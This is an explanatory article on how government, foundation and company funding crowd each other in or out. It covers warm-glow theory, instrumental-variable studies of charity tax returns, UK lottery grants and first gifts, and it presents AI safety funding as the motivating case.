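# Crowding out between philanthropic, government and private research funding: the economic evidence and what it implies for AI safety

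## What crowding out is and how economists measure it

Crowding out is a fall in one funder's spending caused by another funder's spending on the same thing. If a government starts paying for a homeless shelter and the shelter's private donors give less as a result, the government has crowded them out. Crowding in is a rise in one funder's spending caused by another's. Economists have mostly studied these effects in two separate literatures, one on government grants and charitable gifts, the other on public research budgets and companies' own research spending. The question of how one funder's spending affects another's now also comes up in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, where foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies all pay for overlapping work.

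The question matters because what a new dollar achieves depends on how other funders respond. Economists have not agreed on an answer. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, surveyed the statistical studies of company research and found that their results conflict. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, attributed much of the conflict to economists treating very different kinds of public spending, in very different economies, as the same experiment.

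### Dollars per dollar

Studies report crowding out in percentages, elasticities or, in laboratory experiments, tokens. The results are easier to compare when converted to the response per dollar, which is the dollars of other funding gained or lost for each new dollar. A response of −1 is full crowding out, 0 is no effect, and any positive number is crowding in. The total change in funding per new dollar is 1 plus the response. Suppose a foundation gives a charity $1 million and other donors cut their gifts by $300,000 as a result. The response is −0.3, the charity gains $700,000, and each extra dollar in its budget costs the foundation about $1.43.

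Research on company spending usually reports an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Multiplying the elasticity by the ratio of private to public spending gives the response in dollars, meaning the change in private spending for each extra public dollar. For example, if a government spends $50 million a year on research in some industry, companies spend $200 million, and the elasticity is 0.2, then one percent more public money ($0.5 million) brings 0.2 percent more company money ($0.4 million). The response is +0.8, which is 0.2 times a ratio of 4. If companies spent only $25 million, the same elasticity would give a response of +0.1.

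Converting an elasticity into dollars requires knowing how much each sector spends. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that 10 percent more government-financed research brings 5 to 6 percent more private research, but this means 50 to 60 cents on the dollar only where the two sectors spend equal amounts. The conversion can also go badly wrong when someone applies an elasticity from one field to another. If private spending were a hundred times public spending, an elasticity of 0.2 would imply $20 of company money for each extra public dollar. The sensible conclusion is that the elasticity came from places with a different balance of funders and does not apply.

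### The neutrality theorem

In the simplest theory of giving, donors care only about the total provided, so a tax-funded grant lowers their gifts by the same amount, a response of exactly −1. Peter Warr observed this for small grants in 1982, as Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) recount in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, and the result is known as the neutrality theorem.

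Suppose three donors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have incomes of $150, $130 and $120 and give to the same shelter. Each gives until the money they have left for private use equals the shelter's total income from all sources, as a donor would if their satisfaction were the product of those two amounts. The only gifts that meet this condition for all three are $50, $30 and $20, which give the shelter $100 and leave each donor with $100.

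Now the government taxes each of them $10 and gives the $30 to the shelter. If the donors kept giving the same amount, the shelter would have $130 and each donor would have $90 left, which is more money for the shelter and less private spending than any of them wants. So each donor cuts their gift by $10, the amount of the tax.

| | Income | Gift before | Tax | Gift after | Left for private use |
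|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $150 | $50 | $10 | $40 | $100 |
| Ben | $130 | $30 | $10 | $20 | $100 |
| Chloe | $120 | $20 | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| Government grant | | $0 | | $30 | |
| Shelter's total | | $100 | | $100 | |

Crowding out is exact in this example because, at fixed prices, the amount each donor chooses to keep depends only on the shelter's total. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, gave the proof for a closely related case, a transfer of income from one donor to another. Adding the donors' budgets together gives one equation that relates the shelter's total to their combined income, whatever their individual incomes. In the example, each of the three donors keeps an amount equal to the shelter's total, so these four equal amounts add up to $400 and the total is $100. Taxing the donors and giving the proceeds to the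 shelter leaves the same $400 to divide in the same way, so the total stays at $100. This holds even if the donors have different tastes.

The neutrality theorem requires that donors care only about total funding, that everyone who pays the tax already gives, and that the tax reduces no one's gift to zero. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, analyze what happens when redistribution is large enough to change who gives. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that neutrality holds only while the same people keep giving and each can still afford the private spending they chose before.

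The shelter example shows how much the response changes when a condition fails. If the government takes the whole $30 from Chloe, who was giving only $20, she stops giving and still has $10 less for herself than before. Ana and Ben cut their gifts a little, the shelter ends up with $103.33, and the response is −0.89. If the $30 instead comes from a fourth person, Dan, who earns $80 and has never given, the three donors cut their gifts by a total of $22.50. The shelter ends up with $107.50, and the response is −0.75.

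Dan's case also applies to a foundation that brings new money to a field. The foundation has not taken that money from the other donors, so they are in the same position as Ana, Ben and Chloe when Dan pays. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) calls the reaction to such money "unfunded" crowding out, and it is smaller than the reaction to a grant that the donors finance through their own taxes. How much smaller depends on the number of donors. With the preferences in the example, a single donor would give 50 cents less for each outside dollar, three donors would together give 75 cents less, and nine would give 90 cents less. Full crowding out is therefore the wrong benchmark for a new foundation even if all donors care only about results, though crowding out comes close to full when there are many like-minded donors.

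Andreoni and Bergstrom argue that the limits of the theorem matter in practice. In a large economy, voluntary giving falls far short of the best level, and a government that wants more of the public good can always tax enough to get it. Neutrality ends once the government taxes someone more than they would have given.

### Warm glow

Economists have most strongly criticized the assumption that donors care only about the total. It implies that a donor is indifferent between giving $50 and learning that a stranger has given it. It also implies that in large populations only the richest would give, which does not match who donates to the Red Cross. Early statistical estimates were also far from −1, or complete crowding out. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, cites three estimates, of about 28, 13 and 5 percent.

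The economist James Andreoni had by then proposed a different model of donors in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In this model, people care about total funding, but they also get a "warm glow", or satisfaction from the act of giving. Paying taxes brings no warm glow, so a tax-funded grant is an imperfect substitute for a gift.

Warm glow makes crowding out partial. Under neutrality, the donor cuts her gift by the full amount of the tax, so the shelter's total and her private spending are unchanged, but her own gift is smaller. If each additional dollar she gives brings less warm glow than the one before, the last dollar of this smaller gift brings more than the last dollar of her original gift did. The cost of giving a dollar and the good it does are the same as before, so she gives somewhat more than neutrality requires, and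 so does everyone else.

Suppose three identical donors have $100 each and the same preferences as before, except that each also cares about their own gift, a third as much as they care about the shelter. (Satisfaction is the logarithm of private spending, plus the logarithm of the shelter's total, plus a third of the logarithm of one's own gift.) Each gives $40 at the start. After a $10 tax on each donor funds a grant to the shelter, each gives about $33.40, compared with $30 under neutrality. The response is −0.66, and the shelter gains about a third of the grant. If donors cared more about their own gifts, the response would be closer to zero.

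Andreoni's 1993 experiment tested the theorem in conditions meant to favour it. Groups of three students each had seven tokens to keep or put into a common fund, and a table showed the cash payoff for every combination. If the players cared only about their payoffs, each would put in three tokens. Other students played a version in which two tokens from each player went into the fund automatically, as a tax. The prediction was still three tokens each, two as tax and one given voluntarily. The taxed players put in 0.57 tokens more per person, tax included, than the untaxed ones. Their voluntary contributions were therefore lower by 71.5 percent of the tax, a response of about −0.72. In the last round of each game, when nobody could influence their partners' later choices, the response was −0.84.

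Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran an experiment with real gifts. Each participant could pay for books for one particular child whose home had burned, and the researchers controlled how much others gave to that child. When others gave little, the response was −0.97, indistinguishable from full crowding out. When others gave a lot, it was −0.82. The warm-glow model implies this pattern because, as others give more, the good done by another dollar matters less to the donor and the pleasure of giving matters relatively more. Warm glow was present but weak in this experiment, with less than a twentieth of the weight of concern for the child. Because the response depends on how well funded the cause already is, an estimate from a neglected charity may not hold for the same charity after a large funder arrives.

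### How public research money moves company research

Companies fund research when they expect it to be profitable, not for the warm glow of giving. Public money therefore changes their spending by changing the costs or returns of research, which it can do in at least five ways.

- Public projects compete with companies for researchers, whose supply is inelastic in the short run: it grows little when pay rises, since training takes years. Pay goes up and some company projects stop being worthwhile.
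- Public money can replace projects that firms would have paid for anyway. David and Hall add a subtler version, in which firms drop long-term work because they expect to use public results later, or avoid an area because their competitors will get those results too.
- A public contract may pay for a laboratory, instruments or a trained team. Once these fixed costs are covered, the firm's next project is cheaper, and projects that were marginal become worth doing.
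- Knowledge spreads. Public results can open up lines of work for companies and cut the cost of pursuing them, and firms may do more research of their own simply in order to understand and use what the public laboratories find.
- A young firm often cannot borrow against an unfinished idea. A grant lets it start, and may also reassure investors about its quality.

When public funding raises researchers' pay, spending figures can hide crowding out. David and Hall show this with a model in which the number of researchers is fixed, the public budget determines how many the government can hire at the going wage, and companies employ the rest. More public money then always means higher pay and fewer company researchers, but company spending may still rise. Suppose there are 100 researchers paid $100,000 each, 20 in government and 80 in companies. If the government raises its budget from $2 million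 to $3 million and pay climbs to $120,000, the government employs 25 researchers and companies employ 75. Company spending rises from $8 million to $9 million. The response per public dollar is +1, which looks like strong crowding in, but companies do about 6 percent less research and the country does no more than before.

In the model, this happens when a one percent cut in the number of researchers left to the companies raises pay by more than one percent. If pay rises by less than that, company spending falls along with company research. Judging whether a rise in company spending reflects more research therefore requires knowing how much public budgets raise scientists' pay.

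Competition for researchers starts immediately, but knowledge takes years to spread and higher pay takes years to attract students. David and Hall point out that public research could crowd out company research in the short run and crowd it in later, so a study that compares spending within a single year may detect only the crowding out.

### Why simple correlations mislead

Estimating a response by checking whether private money falls where public money rises can mislead, because both often move for the same reason. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives James Andreoni's example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both want to give more to the Red Cross. Suppose that in a quiet year the government gives a relief charity $1 million and donors give $4 million, and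 that after an earthquake they give $3 million and $6 million. The naive response is +1, since both amounts rose by $2 million. But if donors would have given $7.5 million had the government kept to its usual $1 million, the extra $2 million of public money reduced donations by $1.5 million, and the true response is −0.75.

A charity's reputation creates the same bias less visibly, because it attracts both officials and donors. The bias can also run the other way. When a government funds a charity because donors have left, the grant looks like the cause of their leaving. Studies of company research face a similar bias, because governments consider what industry is already doing when they set research budgets. Economists have three main ways around the problem.

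An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation in funding, used to separate the effect of the funding from the reasons it was given. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a study of nineteenth-century English poor relief that used a county's distance from London as the instrument. Counties near the capital paid more relief to stop their labourers from leaving. The study found no crowding out. The method works only if distance had no other link to charitable giving, but the counties near London may also have been richer.

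A before-and-after comparison with a control group takes the change in funding for groups that received new money and subtracts the change for similar groups that did not. In another study that IZA World of Labor describes, researchers compared gifts to education in US states that did and did not put lottery revenue into education, and found that the lottery money lowered gifts by 8 percent. Converting this to a response per dollar would require knowing how large the gifts and the lottery money were. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, but it assumes that gifts in both groups would have moved in parallel without the lottery money.

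In a laboratory the experimenter sets the grant, so nothing else can have caused both the grant and the gifts. But the setting is less realistic, because the stakes are small, the players are often students, and there are no charities that might cut back their fundraising after a grant. The results can also depend heavily on wording. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowding out was either zero or complete, depending on how the researchers described the tax to participants.

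### Displaced money and lost money

Crowding out measured at a single institute can overstate the loss to its field, because a donor who withdraws money may give it to another institute in the same field. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a research institute, and another donor responds by withdrawing $600,000, then gives $500,000 of it to a second institute in the field and spends $100,000 on themselves. The response per dollar of the foundation's grant is −0.6 at the first institute but only −0.1 for the field as a whole, because the $500,000 was displaced within the field and only the $100,000 was lost to it.

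Warr's theorem does little to help predict the split. In the pure case, donors use the money they withdraw to pay the tax, so none is left for other causes, and Warr notes that the proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods. There is also little data. IZA World of Labor reports a comparison of 19 countries in which higher public spending on core welfare was associated with more private giving in other fields. We would expect this pattern if donors shift their giving to other causes, but a correlation across countries is subject to all the biases above.

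Whether displacement is harmful also depends on what the money was funding before. David and Hall question whether crowding out is always bad. They point out that when companies are racing toward nearly the same invention, society would lose little if some dropped out, though they doubt this is common. A funder who cares about one institute should count every withdrawn dollar as a loss, but a funder who cares about the field needs to know where the money went. Charities' accounts, which many of the studies rely on, record what a charity received but not where a departing donor gave next.

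## Government grants to charities in the United States and Canada

American and Canadian charities file yearly tax returns that list private gifts, government grants and fundraising costs on separate lines. Since the 1990s economists have used these returns to study how a charity's gifts change when its grants do. In the best-known studies, gifts fall by about 50 cents to $1 for each extra dollar of grants, a much larger drop than in most other studies outside the laboratory. These studies attribute most of the drop to charities doing less fundraising once they have a grant.

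### The first corrected estimate

In *Does the government crowd-out private donations?*, Payne (1998) followed 430 American charities from 1982 to 1992, including shelters, food banks, job-training centres and family services. The average charity received about $800,000 a year in private gifts and $1.9 million in government grants. In a simple comparison of changes in each charity's grants and gifts, an extra dollar of grants was associated with about one cent less in gifts.

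That comparison has the same bias as the Red Cross example. Payne's instrumental variable was the amount governments paid directly to individuals in each state through pensions, medical benefits, food stamps and similar programmes. These payments address many of the same needs as the charities, and Payne assumed they affect gifts to a charity only through its grants. With this correction, the response was −0.53.

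The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.12. Payments to individuals also predicted grants poorly. The F-statistic for that link was about 2, and economists usually want at least 10. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a donor who sees food stamp spending rise may decide that the food bank needs less, regardless of its grant. Payne's result is better evidence that the bias is large than of the exact size of the response.

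### Donors giving less or charities asking less

Gifts to a charity can fall after a government grant because donors feel that they have already given through their taxes, or because the charity stops asking them. Payne treated charities as passive, which leaves out the second reason. Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to separate the two in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, using tax returns from 8,062 social service charities between 1985 and 2002. On average, these charities received $787,000 a year in gifts and $905,000 in grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

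They estimated how much gifts and fundraising spending each change when grants rise by a dollar, and how much a dollar of fundraising brings in. Multiplying the change in fundraising spending by the amount each dollar brings in gives the gifts lost because the charity cut its fundraising. The rest of the change in gifts is the donors' own reaction to the grant.

Andreoni and Payne used the seniority of each state's members of the House of Representatives as an instrument for government grants, because these members influence how much federal money reaches charities in their state. As instruments for fundraising, they used a charity's debts and its spending on premises, reasoning that a charity with bigger bills asks for more money while its donors hardly notice the bills.

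In total, gifts fell by 76 cents for each dollar of grants. Charities spent 14 cents less on fundraising per dollar of grants, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in $5.64, so the cut in fundraising reduced gifts by about 80 cents. This is slightly more than the total fall, which implies that donors themselves responded to the grants by giving slightly more.

| Effect of a $100,000 grant on the average charity | |
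|---|---|
| Spending on fundraising | −$14,100 |
| Gifts lost because the charity asks less | −$79,800 |
| Donors' own reaction | +$4,100 |
| Total change in gifts | −$75,700 |
| Extra money for services | +$38,400 |

The last line includes the money that the charity saves on fundraising, so the response is about −0.62 when measured by what the charity can spend on its work.

An earlier draft, Andreoni and Payne (2010), put crowding out at 72 percent, and the published abstract puts it at about 75 percent. This difference is small compared with the margin of error, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the response runs from about −1.34 to −0.18. The estimate varies more with the choice of charities. The response is −0.55 when crime-prevention and legal charities are excluded and −1.26 when environmental charities are added, although neither figure is statistically distinguishable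 from the main estimate. The sample excludes charities that never reported fundraising costs, so the results apply only to charities that actively raise money.

The instrument for grants is stronger than Payne's, with an F-statistic of about 7, but its effect is in an unexpected direction, with charities receiving smaller grants when their state's representatives had served longer. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may steer money toward programmes that pay individuals directly, and they concede that either sign could be explained.

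The split between donors and fundraising is less certain than the total. The donors' reaction is the difference between two imprecise estimates, so a figure of +0.04 means only that no clear reaction is visible. The estimate of $5.64 per fundraising dollar could also be too high, because charities may underreport their fundraising and a growing charity may move to larger premises because its gifts are rising. If the true return were $3, reduced fundraising would account for 42 cents of the loss and donors' own withdrawal for the other 34.

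### Why a charity with a grant asks for less

Suppose a shelter raises money by writing to past donors and holding an annual gala, which costs $15,000 and brings in $80,000. If the shelter wins a $100,000 grant, it can cancel the gala, giving up $65,000 in net income, and still have $35,000 more to spend on beds and meals.

According to NBER's summary of Andreoni's research, most charities set a funding goal for the year and more or less stop raising money when they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in well over a dollar. A grant covers part of the goal, so the charity reaches it with fewer appeals. It may then drop an event that a business would keep, such as one that earned more than five times its cost.

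The managers have little reason to raise more. The law forbids them to keep a surplus, and many regard fundraising as a chore that takes staff away from the work they came to do. Donors and rating agencies also dislike high fundraising costs. Charity Navigator, an American rating service, gave its lowest rating to food banks that raised less than $5 for each dollar they spent on fundraising. Because these ratings use the average return, they can discourage a worthwhile appeal. A charity that spends $50,000 to raise $500,000 gets $10 for each dollar spent. If it spends another $50,000 and raises another $150,000, it is $100,000 better off, but its average return drops to $6.50.

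Making fewer appeals then reduces donations, because many people give only when someone asks. NBER's summary describes an experiment with the Salvation Army, a Christian charity whose bell ringers collect money outside American shops. When bell ringers stood at both entrances of a grocery store, so that shoppers could not easily avoid them, saying "Please give today" nearly doubled donations compared with ringing the bell without speaking.

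In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), Andreoni and Payne modeled how grants affect charities that compete for donors. In their model, a charity that receives a grant cuts fundraising partly because it would rather spend on services and partly because the grant makes donors less willing to give, so each appeal raises less. They tested the model on 534 social service charities and 233 arts organizations. A $1,000 grant reduced fundraising by $54 at the social service charities and by $265 at the arts organizations.

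If government grants crowd out private gifts because charities cut back on fundraising, a funder can counteract this. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private gifts. Their estimates imply that a charity that kept up its fundraising would lose no gifts. However, the field as a whole gains nothing if donors would otherwise have given the same money to another charity in it.

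### Canada: which gifts fall

Canadian tax returns give more detail about where charities' money comes from, with separate figures for gifts for which the charity issued a tax receipt, mostly from individuals; proceeds from events such as galas and sponsored runs; and grants from foundations and other charities. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) used the returns of about 12,200 social welfare and community charities outside Quebec. Most were small, and the average charity received $49,000 in gifts and $88,000 in government funding.

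Their instruments were again political: how long each province's members of the federal parliament had served, which party they belonged to, and whether that party also governed the province. Four combinations of these measures gave total responses between −0.83 and −0.98. All three sources of income fell.

| Response per grant dollar | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts with a tax receipt | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.36 |
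| Fundraising events | −0.55 | −0.51 | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Foundations and other charities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| All private giving (separate estimate) | −0.86 | −0.84 | −0.83 | −0.98 |

In the 2013 figures, direct gifts by individuals fall by 19 to 36 cents per grant dollar. They rise only in a calculation that holds fundraising constant, by 24 to 41 cents. People often cite this research as showing that grants do not reduce direct gifts. Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, a 2011 version with about 6,000 charities, did find that. NBER's 2019 summary reports that grants increase such gifts.

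That calculation is fragile because it assumes that each grant dollar cuts fundraising by 22 cents, the largest of four estimates. The others are 2, 10 and 20 cents, and none of the four is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.11, so at 22 cents, reduced fundraising explains more than the entire 84-cent fall in gifts. At 10 cents it explains 51 cents of the fall, and at 2 cents it explains about 10 cents. The Canadian data therefore give much clearer evidence of a large fall in gifts than of its cause.

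The finding of near-complete crowding out applies to small charities, because Andreoni and Payne dropped any charity whose revenue was ever in the top 10 percent. They did this because some returns appear to overstate a charity's income a hundredfold, where a scanner missed the decimal point. Including those charities gives a response of −0.22, with a margin of error wide enough to cover both zero and full crowding out. Dropping only the top 5 percent gives −0.52.

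Andreoni and Payne reason that the money lost from foundations and other charities will probably stay in the charitable sector, because someone has already donated it and it must go to some charitable purpose. They put this part at about one third of the fall, so at most two thirds of the lost money leaves the sector. This matches the last two columns of the table. In the first two, foundations and other charities account for less than a fifth of the fall, so up to about four fifths could leave. The sector loses at most 56 to 74 cents per grant dollar, and less if individuals and event guests also give elsewhere. The 2011 version had put the potential loss at about half of the measured crowding out.

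Of these results, the fall in foundation money is the closest to the case of one large funder reacting to another. Andreoni and Payne believe that foundations know a charity's finances well, learn little about its quality from a government grant, and conclude that their own money will do more good elsewhere. Foundations are also exempt from tax in many countries. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that they therefore have less reason than taxpayers to feel that they have already paid for the grant, and would withdraw because the need has shrunk. A foundation that withdraws for this reason may move its money to a cause outside the field that the government neglects.

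### What the averages hide

Reviews that pool many studies report much smaller estimates. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, found that two thirds of earlier estimates were negative and one third positive. In experiments, each extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of $0.64 (95 percent interval $0.58 to $0.70). In all other studies, it was associated with an average increase of $0.06.

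*The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* (Lu, 2016) combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found an average correlation between grants and gifts of 0.01 to 0.06. A correlation measures how closely two amounts move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, not how many dollars gifts change for each dollar of grants. Even a correlation of 0.06 means that grants account for less than half a percent of the variation in gifts. Lu concludes that the debate over crowding out might be unfounded. The updated IZA World of Labor review more cautiously finds that crowding out is usually small or incomplete outside laboratory experiments, and it advises governments not to worry too much about it.

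Pooling studies averages out errors that differ between studies, but not an error that most of them share. The three studies of tax returns show how large the shared error may be, because each reports both a simple comparison and a corrected estimate for the same charities.

| Response per grant dollar | Simple comparison | With instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, United States | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| Andreoni and Payne, United States | +0.03 | −0.76 |
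| Andreoni and Payne, Canada | −0.01 | −0.83 to −0.98 |

The simple comparisons almost exactly match the pooled averages. An average near zero is to be expected if most of the pooled studies did not correct for the disasters, reputations and local needs that make gifts and grants rise and fall together. Lu also found that results differ partly because some studies made such a correction and others did not, and partly because only some followed the same charities over time.

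The laboratory average of −0.64 measures how donors respond when they know exactly how much the "government" has given, pay for it themselves through an explicit tax, and share the cause with only a few other donors. De Wit and colleagues note that all of these conditions strengthen crowding out, and that real donors know very little about the grants a charity receives. An experiment also has no fundraiser who might stop asking. It is therefore quite possible for informed donors to withdraw 64 cents in a laboratory, for uninformed donors to withdraw nothing in real life, and for charities to lose 76 cents anyway because they ask less. The similarity between 64 and 76 is probably a coincidence, so the laboratory average does little to support the corrected estimates.

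Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between charities. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel 2014) also used a large panel of US tax returns, and found that each grant dollar crowded in 10 to 30 cents of donations. The effect was stronger for younger charities, as one would expect if grants signal quality, because donors know less about them. A comparison of winners and losers of UK lottery grants also found no crowding out. But *Crowding Out of Private Contributions by Government Funding*, a Canadian study, found that crowding out at charities serving Indigenous people was usually larger than at other charities, and never smaller.

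The corrected estimates cover established charities that actively raise money and receive ordinary government funding. These estimates deserve more weight than the pooled averages for such charities, and a response between −0.5 and −0.8 is a reasonable working figure. But the evidence is narrower than one would expect from the number of charities. Payne took part in all three studies, and all three rely on instruments that vary by state or province. Andreoni and Payne acknowledge that their margins of error may be too small because the 12,200 Canadian charities share the political histories of only nine provinces.

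If a charity's fundraising doesn't change, the best-supported estimate of donors' own reaction to a government grant is near zero, and the reaction may well be positive for a young or little-known charity. Foundations may be a partial exception, because they pay closer attention. In the Canadian calculation that holds fundraising constant, the reaction of foundations and other charities was between −0.01 and −0.14, but this range comes from one country and depends on the same uncertain estimate of how far fundraising fell.

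### Private giving after the 2025 foreign-aid freeze

If government grants crowd out private gifts, cutting grants should increase giving. A test of this came in early 2025, when the Trump administration froze US foreign aid and then closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of it. Beaty (2025), in *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs*, reports that emergency funds raised over $125 million within eight months. More than $110 million of this went to 80 programmes that current and former USAID staff had identified as especially effective, in an effort called Project Resource Optimization.

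US foreign aid totalled $64 billion in 2023, or about $43 billion over eight months. The emergency funds equal 0.3 percent of that, so the response would be −0.003 if the government had withdrawn all of its aid, but it withdrew only part. If it had withdrawn a tenth, the response would be about −0.03, and private donors would have had to give about $2.3 billion to match Payne's estimate of −0.53.

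The visible response was thus tiny, but the episode is a poor basis for an estimate. The $125 million covers only the emergency funds, and other private gifts take many months to appear in public records. GiveWell, a grantmaker, alone gave $34 million in response to the cuts, of which only $1.9 million went to a programme that Project Resource Optimization had recommended. Village Enterprise, an antipoverty charity, received $1.3 million through the project but raised another $2 million by appealing to its own donors. This is the reverse of charities cutting their fundraising when they receive government grants. Such appeals do not always work. De Wit and colleagues cite German evidence that charities that lose government money can enter a "starvation cycle" in which raising money becomes harder and harder.

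However, some of the $125 million was not additional. Jacob and Annie Ma-Weaver, a couple in San Francisco, gave more than $1 million that they had vaguely planned to give away later in life. Some foundations paid out more than they had intended for the year, which may leave them less for later years. To count such gifts properly, one would need to know what these donors would have given, and when, if the aid had continued.

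Dollars are also a misleading measure of how much private donors replaced, because donors did not try to replace whole programmes. Helen Keller Intl, a nutrition and health charity, had been running a $7 million-a-year nutrition programme in Nigeria and asked private funders for $1.5 million to continue its most essential parts. If those parts produced more benefit per dollar than the rest, donors replaced a larger share of the programme's benefit than of its budget.

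The response to a sudden cut of billions of dollars is also weak evidence about ordinary grants. The estimates from tax returns describe modest changes at charities that already had private donors, whereas many aid programmes had depended on a single government. Some donors also held back deliberately. Dean Karlan, USAID's chief economist when the freeze began, described the problem as moral hazard, because if private donors step in when a government abandons its programmes, the government has less reason not to do it again.

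## UK lottery grants and large first gifts: when one funder attracts others

Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications for UK National Lottery grants. They found no lasting crowding out at small charities and some signs of crowding in at medium-sized ones. Two of the three also produced the estimates of heavy crowding out in the United States and Canada, so the difference in results probably comes more from the grants and the method than from the researchers.

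### How the lottery chose its winners

The lottery gives 28 pence of every £1 in ticket sales to good causes. Its largest programme for charities, Grants for Large Projects, took applications for £60,000 or more. It funded 61 percent of the applications in the study between September 2002 and early 2006. The average grant was about £151,000, and charities could receive the money over up to three years. Most applicants proposed something new, such as a volunteer bureau for a town.

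Assessors interviewed each applicant by telephone and scored the application on seven criteria:

- how well managed and financially sound the charity was
- whether the project's budget was realistic
- whether the charity reflected and involved the community it served
- whether the project had clear outcomes and a plan to monitor them
- whether it would bring long-term change
- whether it met a clear need
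- whether it helped disadvantaged groups

A committee of paid part-time members then decided which applications to fund. A high score helped, but there was no pass mark, and committees often rejected one application while funding another with a lower score. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that members gave the criteria different weights, wanted a balance of causes and regions, and had more money or less competition at some meetings than at others.

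This discretion created winners and losers of similar quality. The study compared how their total incomes changed after the decision, first for all applicants and then for two narrower groups. One was 3,133 applications that scored between the lowest winner and the highest loser at the same meeting, so the committee could have funded or rejected any of them. The other was 1,581 applications that might have had the opposite result at a different meeting. These were winners who scored below the average for all winners and losers who scored above it, so the losers had higher scores on average than the winners, 5.3 against 4.5.

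### What a grant did to total income

Winning a grant raised a charity's yearly income, including the grant, by a little over 20 percent on average. The increase was about 50 percent at small charities (incomes of £10,000 to £100,000) and 20 percent at medium ones (£100,000 to £1 million). Larger charities showed no clear change, but this is weak evidence of crowding out. At charities with incomes above £5 million, the typical grant was about half a percent of a year's income, far smaller than the estimate's margin of error of about 7 percent either way.

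Andreoni and colleagues also measured crowding out by estimating how much total income rose for each pound of grant. Subtracting that pound gives the change in income from other sources.

| Response per pound of grant | Small, 3 years | Small, 5 years | Medium, 3 years | Medium, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.64 |
| Close calls at the same meeting | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.52 | +0.11 |
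| Close calls across meetings | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.22 | +0.50 |

For small charities, the five-year response is close to zero in all three comparisons. The 95 percent confidence interval for all applicants runs from −0.29 to +0.30, which excludes values near the American and Canadian figures.

The evidence for medium charities is much weaker, and the study leaves crowding in there plausible but not established. The estimate of +0.64 implies that a charity with the typical £140,000 grant also gained about £90,000 from other sources over five years. But the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it relies heavily on income in the fourth year after the decision, which the data cover only for grants awarded by 2004. Among close decisions made at the same meeting, medium charities lost 52 pence of other income per pound of grant in the first three years, a statistically significant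 fall, and made it up only later.

Winners' incomes were still higher in the fourth year, at least two years after the last payment was due. A large grant may let a charity grow and stay larger. Winners were also about 27 percent less likely to stop reporting their income, which usually suggests that a charity has closed. This difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for the charities' other characteristics. If grants keep charities open, comparing only the survivors' incomes understates the benefit.

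The British comparison is less exposed to the bias in the uncorrected US and Canadian comparisons, which also gave a response near zero. The unsuccessful British applicants wanted the same kind of grant at the same time as the winners, and their incomes had been growing just as fast before the decision. Committees may still have been able to see which charities were about to grow.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the contrast with North America mainly to what the grants paid for. A charity that would never have opened a volunteer bureau without the lottery would probably not have raised money for one elsewhere. The grant therefore had little other funding to displace, and the charity had less reason to cut back fundraising for its existing work. A matching requirement cannot explain the result, because only charities with incomes of £5 million or more had to cover part of the project's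 cost themselves.

### Getting past a fixed cost

Some projects are worthless until they are fully funded. Suppose a clinic costs $100,000 to open, and each of four donors would pay up to $40,000 to see it open, or $160,000 in total. If the other three give nothing, the fourth would have to pay $100,000 for something worth $40,000 to her, so she gives nothing either. The four may therefore all give nothing, even though they would all prefer to share the cost.

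If a foundation now gives $65,000, the missing $35,000 is less than the clinic is worth to any single donor. It no longer makes sense for all of them to hold back, so they give the $35,000 and the clinic opens. The response is $35,000 divided by $65,000, or +0.54, which means each foundation dollar brings in 54 cents from other donors.

The response depends on the size of the first gift. A gift of $30,000 leaves $70,000 to raise, which is too much for any one donor, so it may attract nothing. A gift of $90,000 attracts only the last $10,000, a response of +0.11. If the four donors had already agreed to pay $25,000 each, the foundation's $65,000 would replace $65,000 of their money, a response of −1. A first gift can therefore crowd in other donations this way only if the project would otherwise have failed.

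Fundraisers act as if large first gifts attract other donors. According to NBER's summary, a rule of thumb in campaigns for buildings or expansion is to raise about 30 percent of the goal from a few large donors before announcing the campaign.

### Signalling quality

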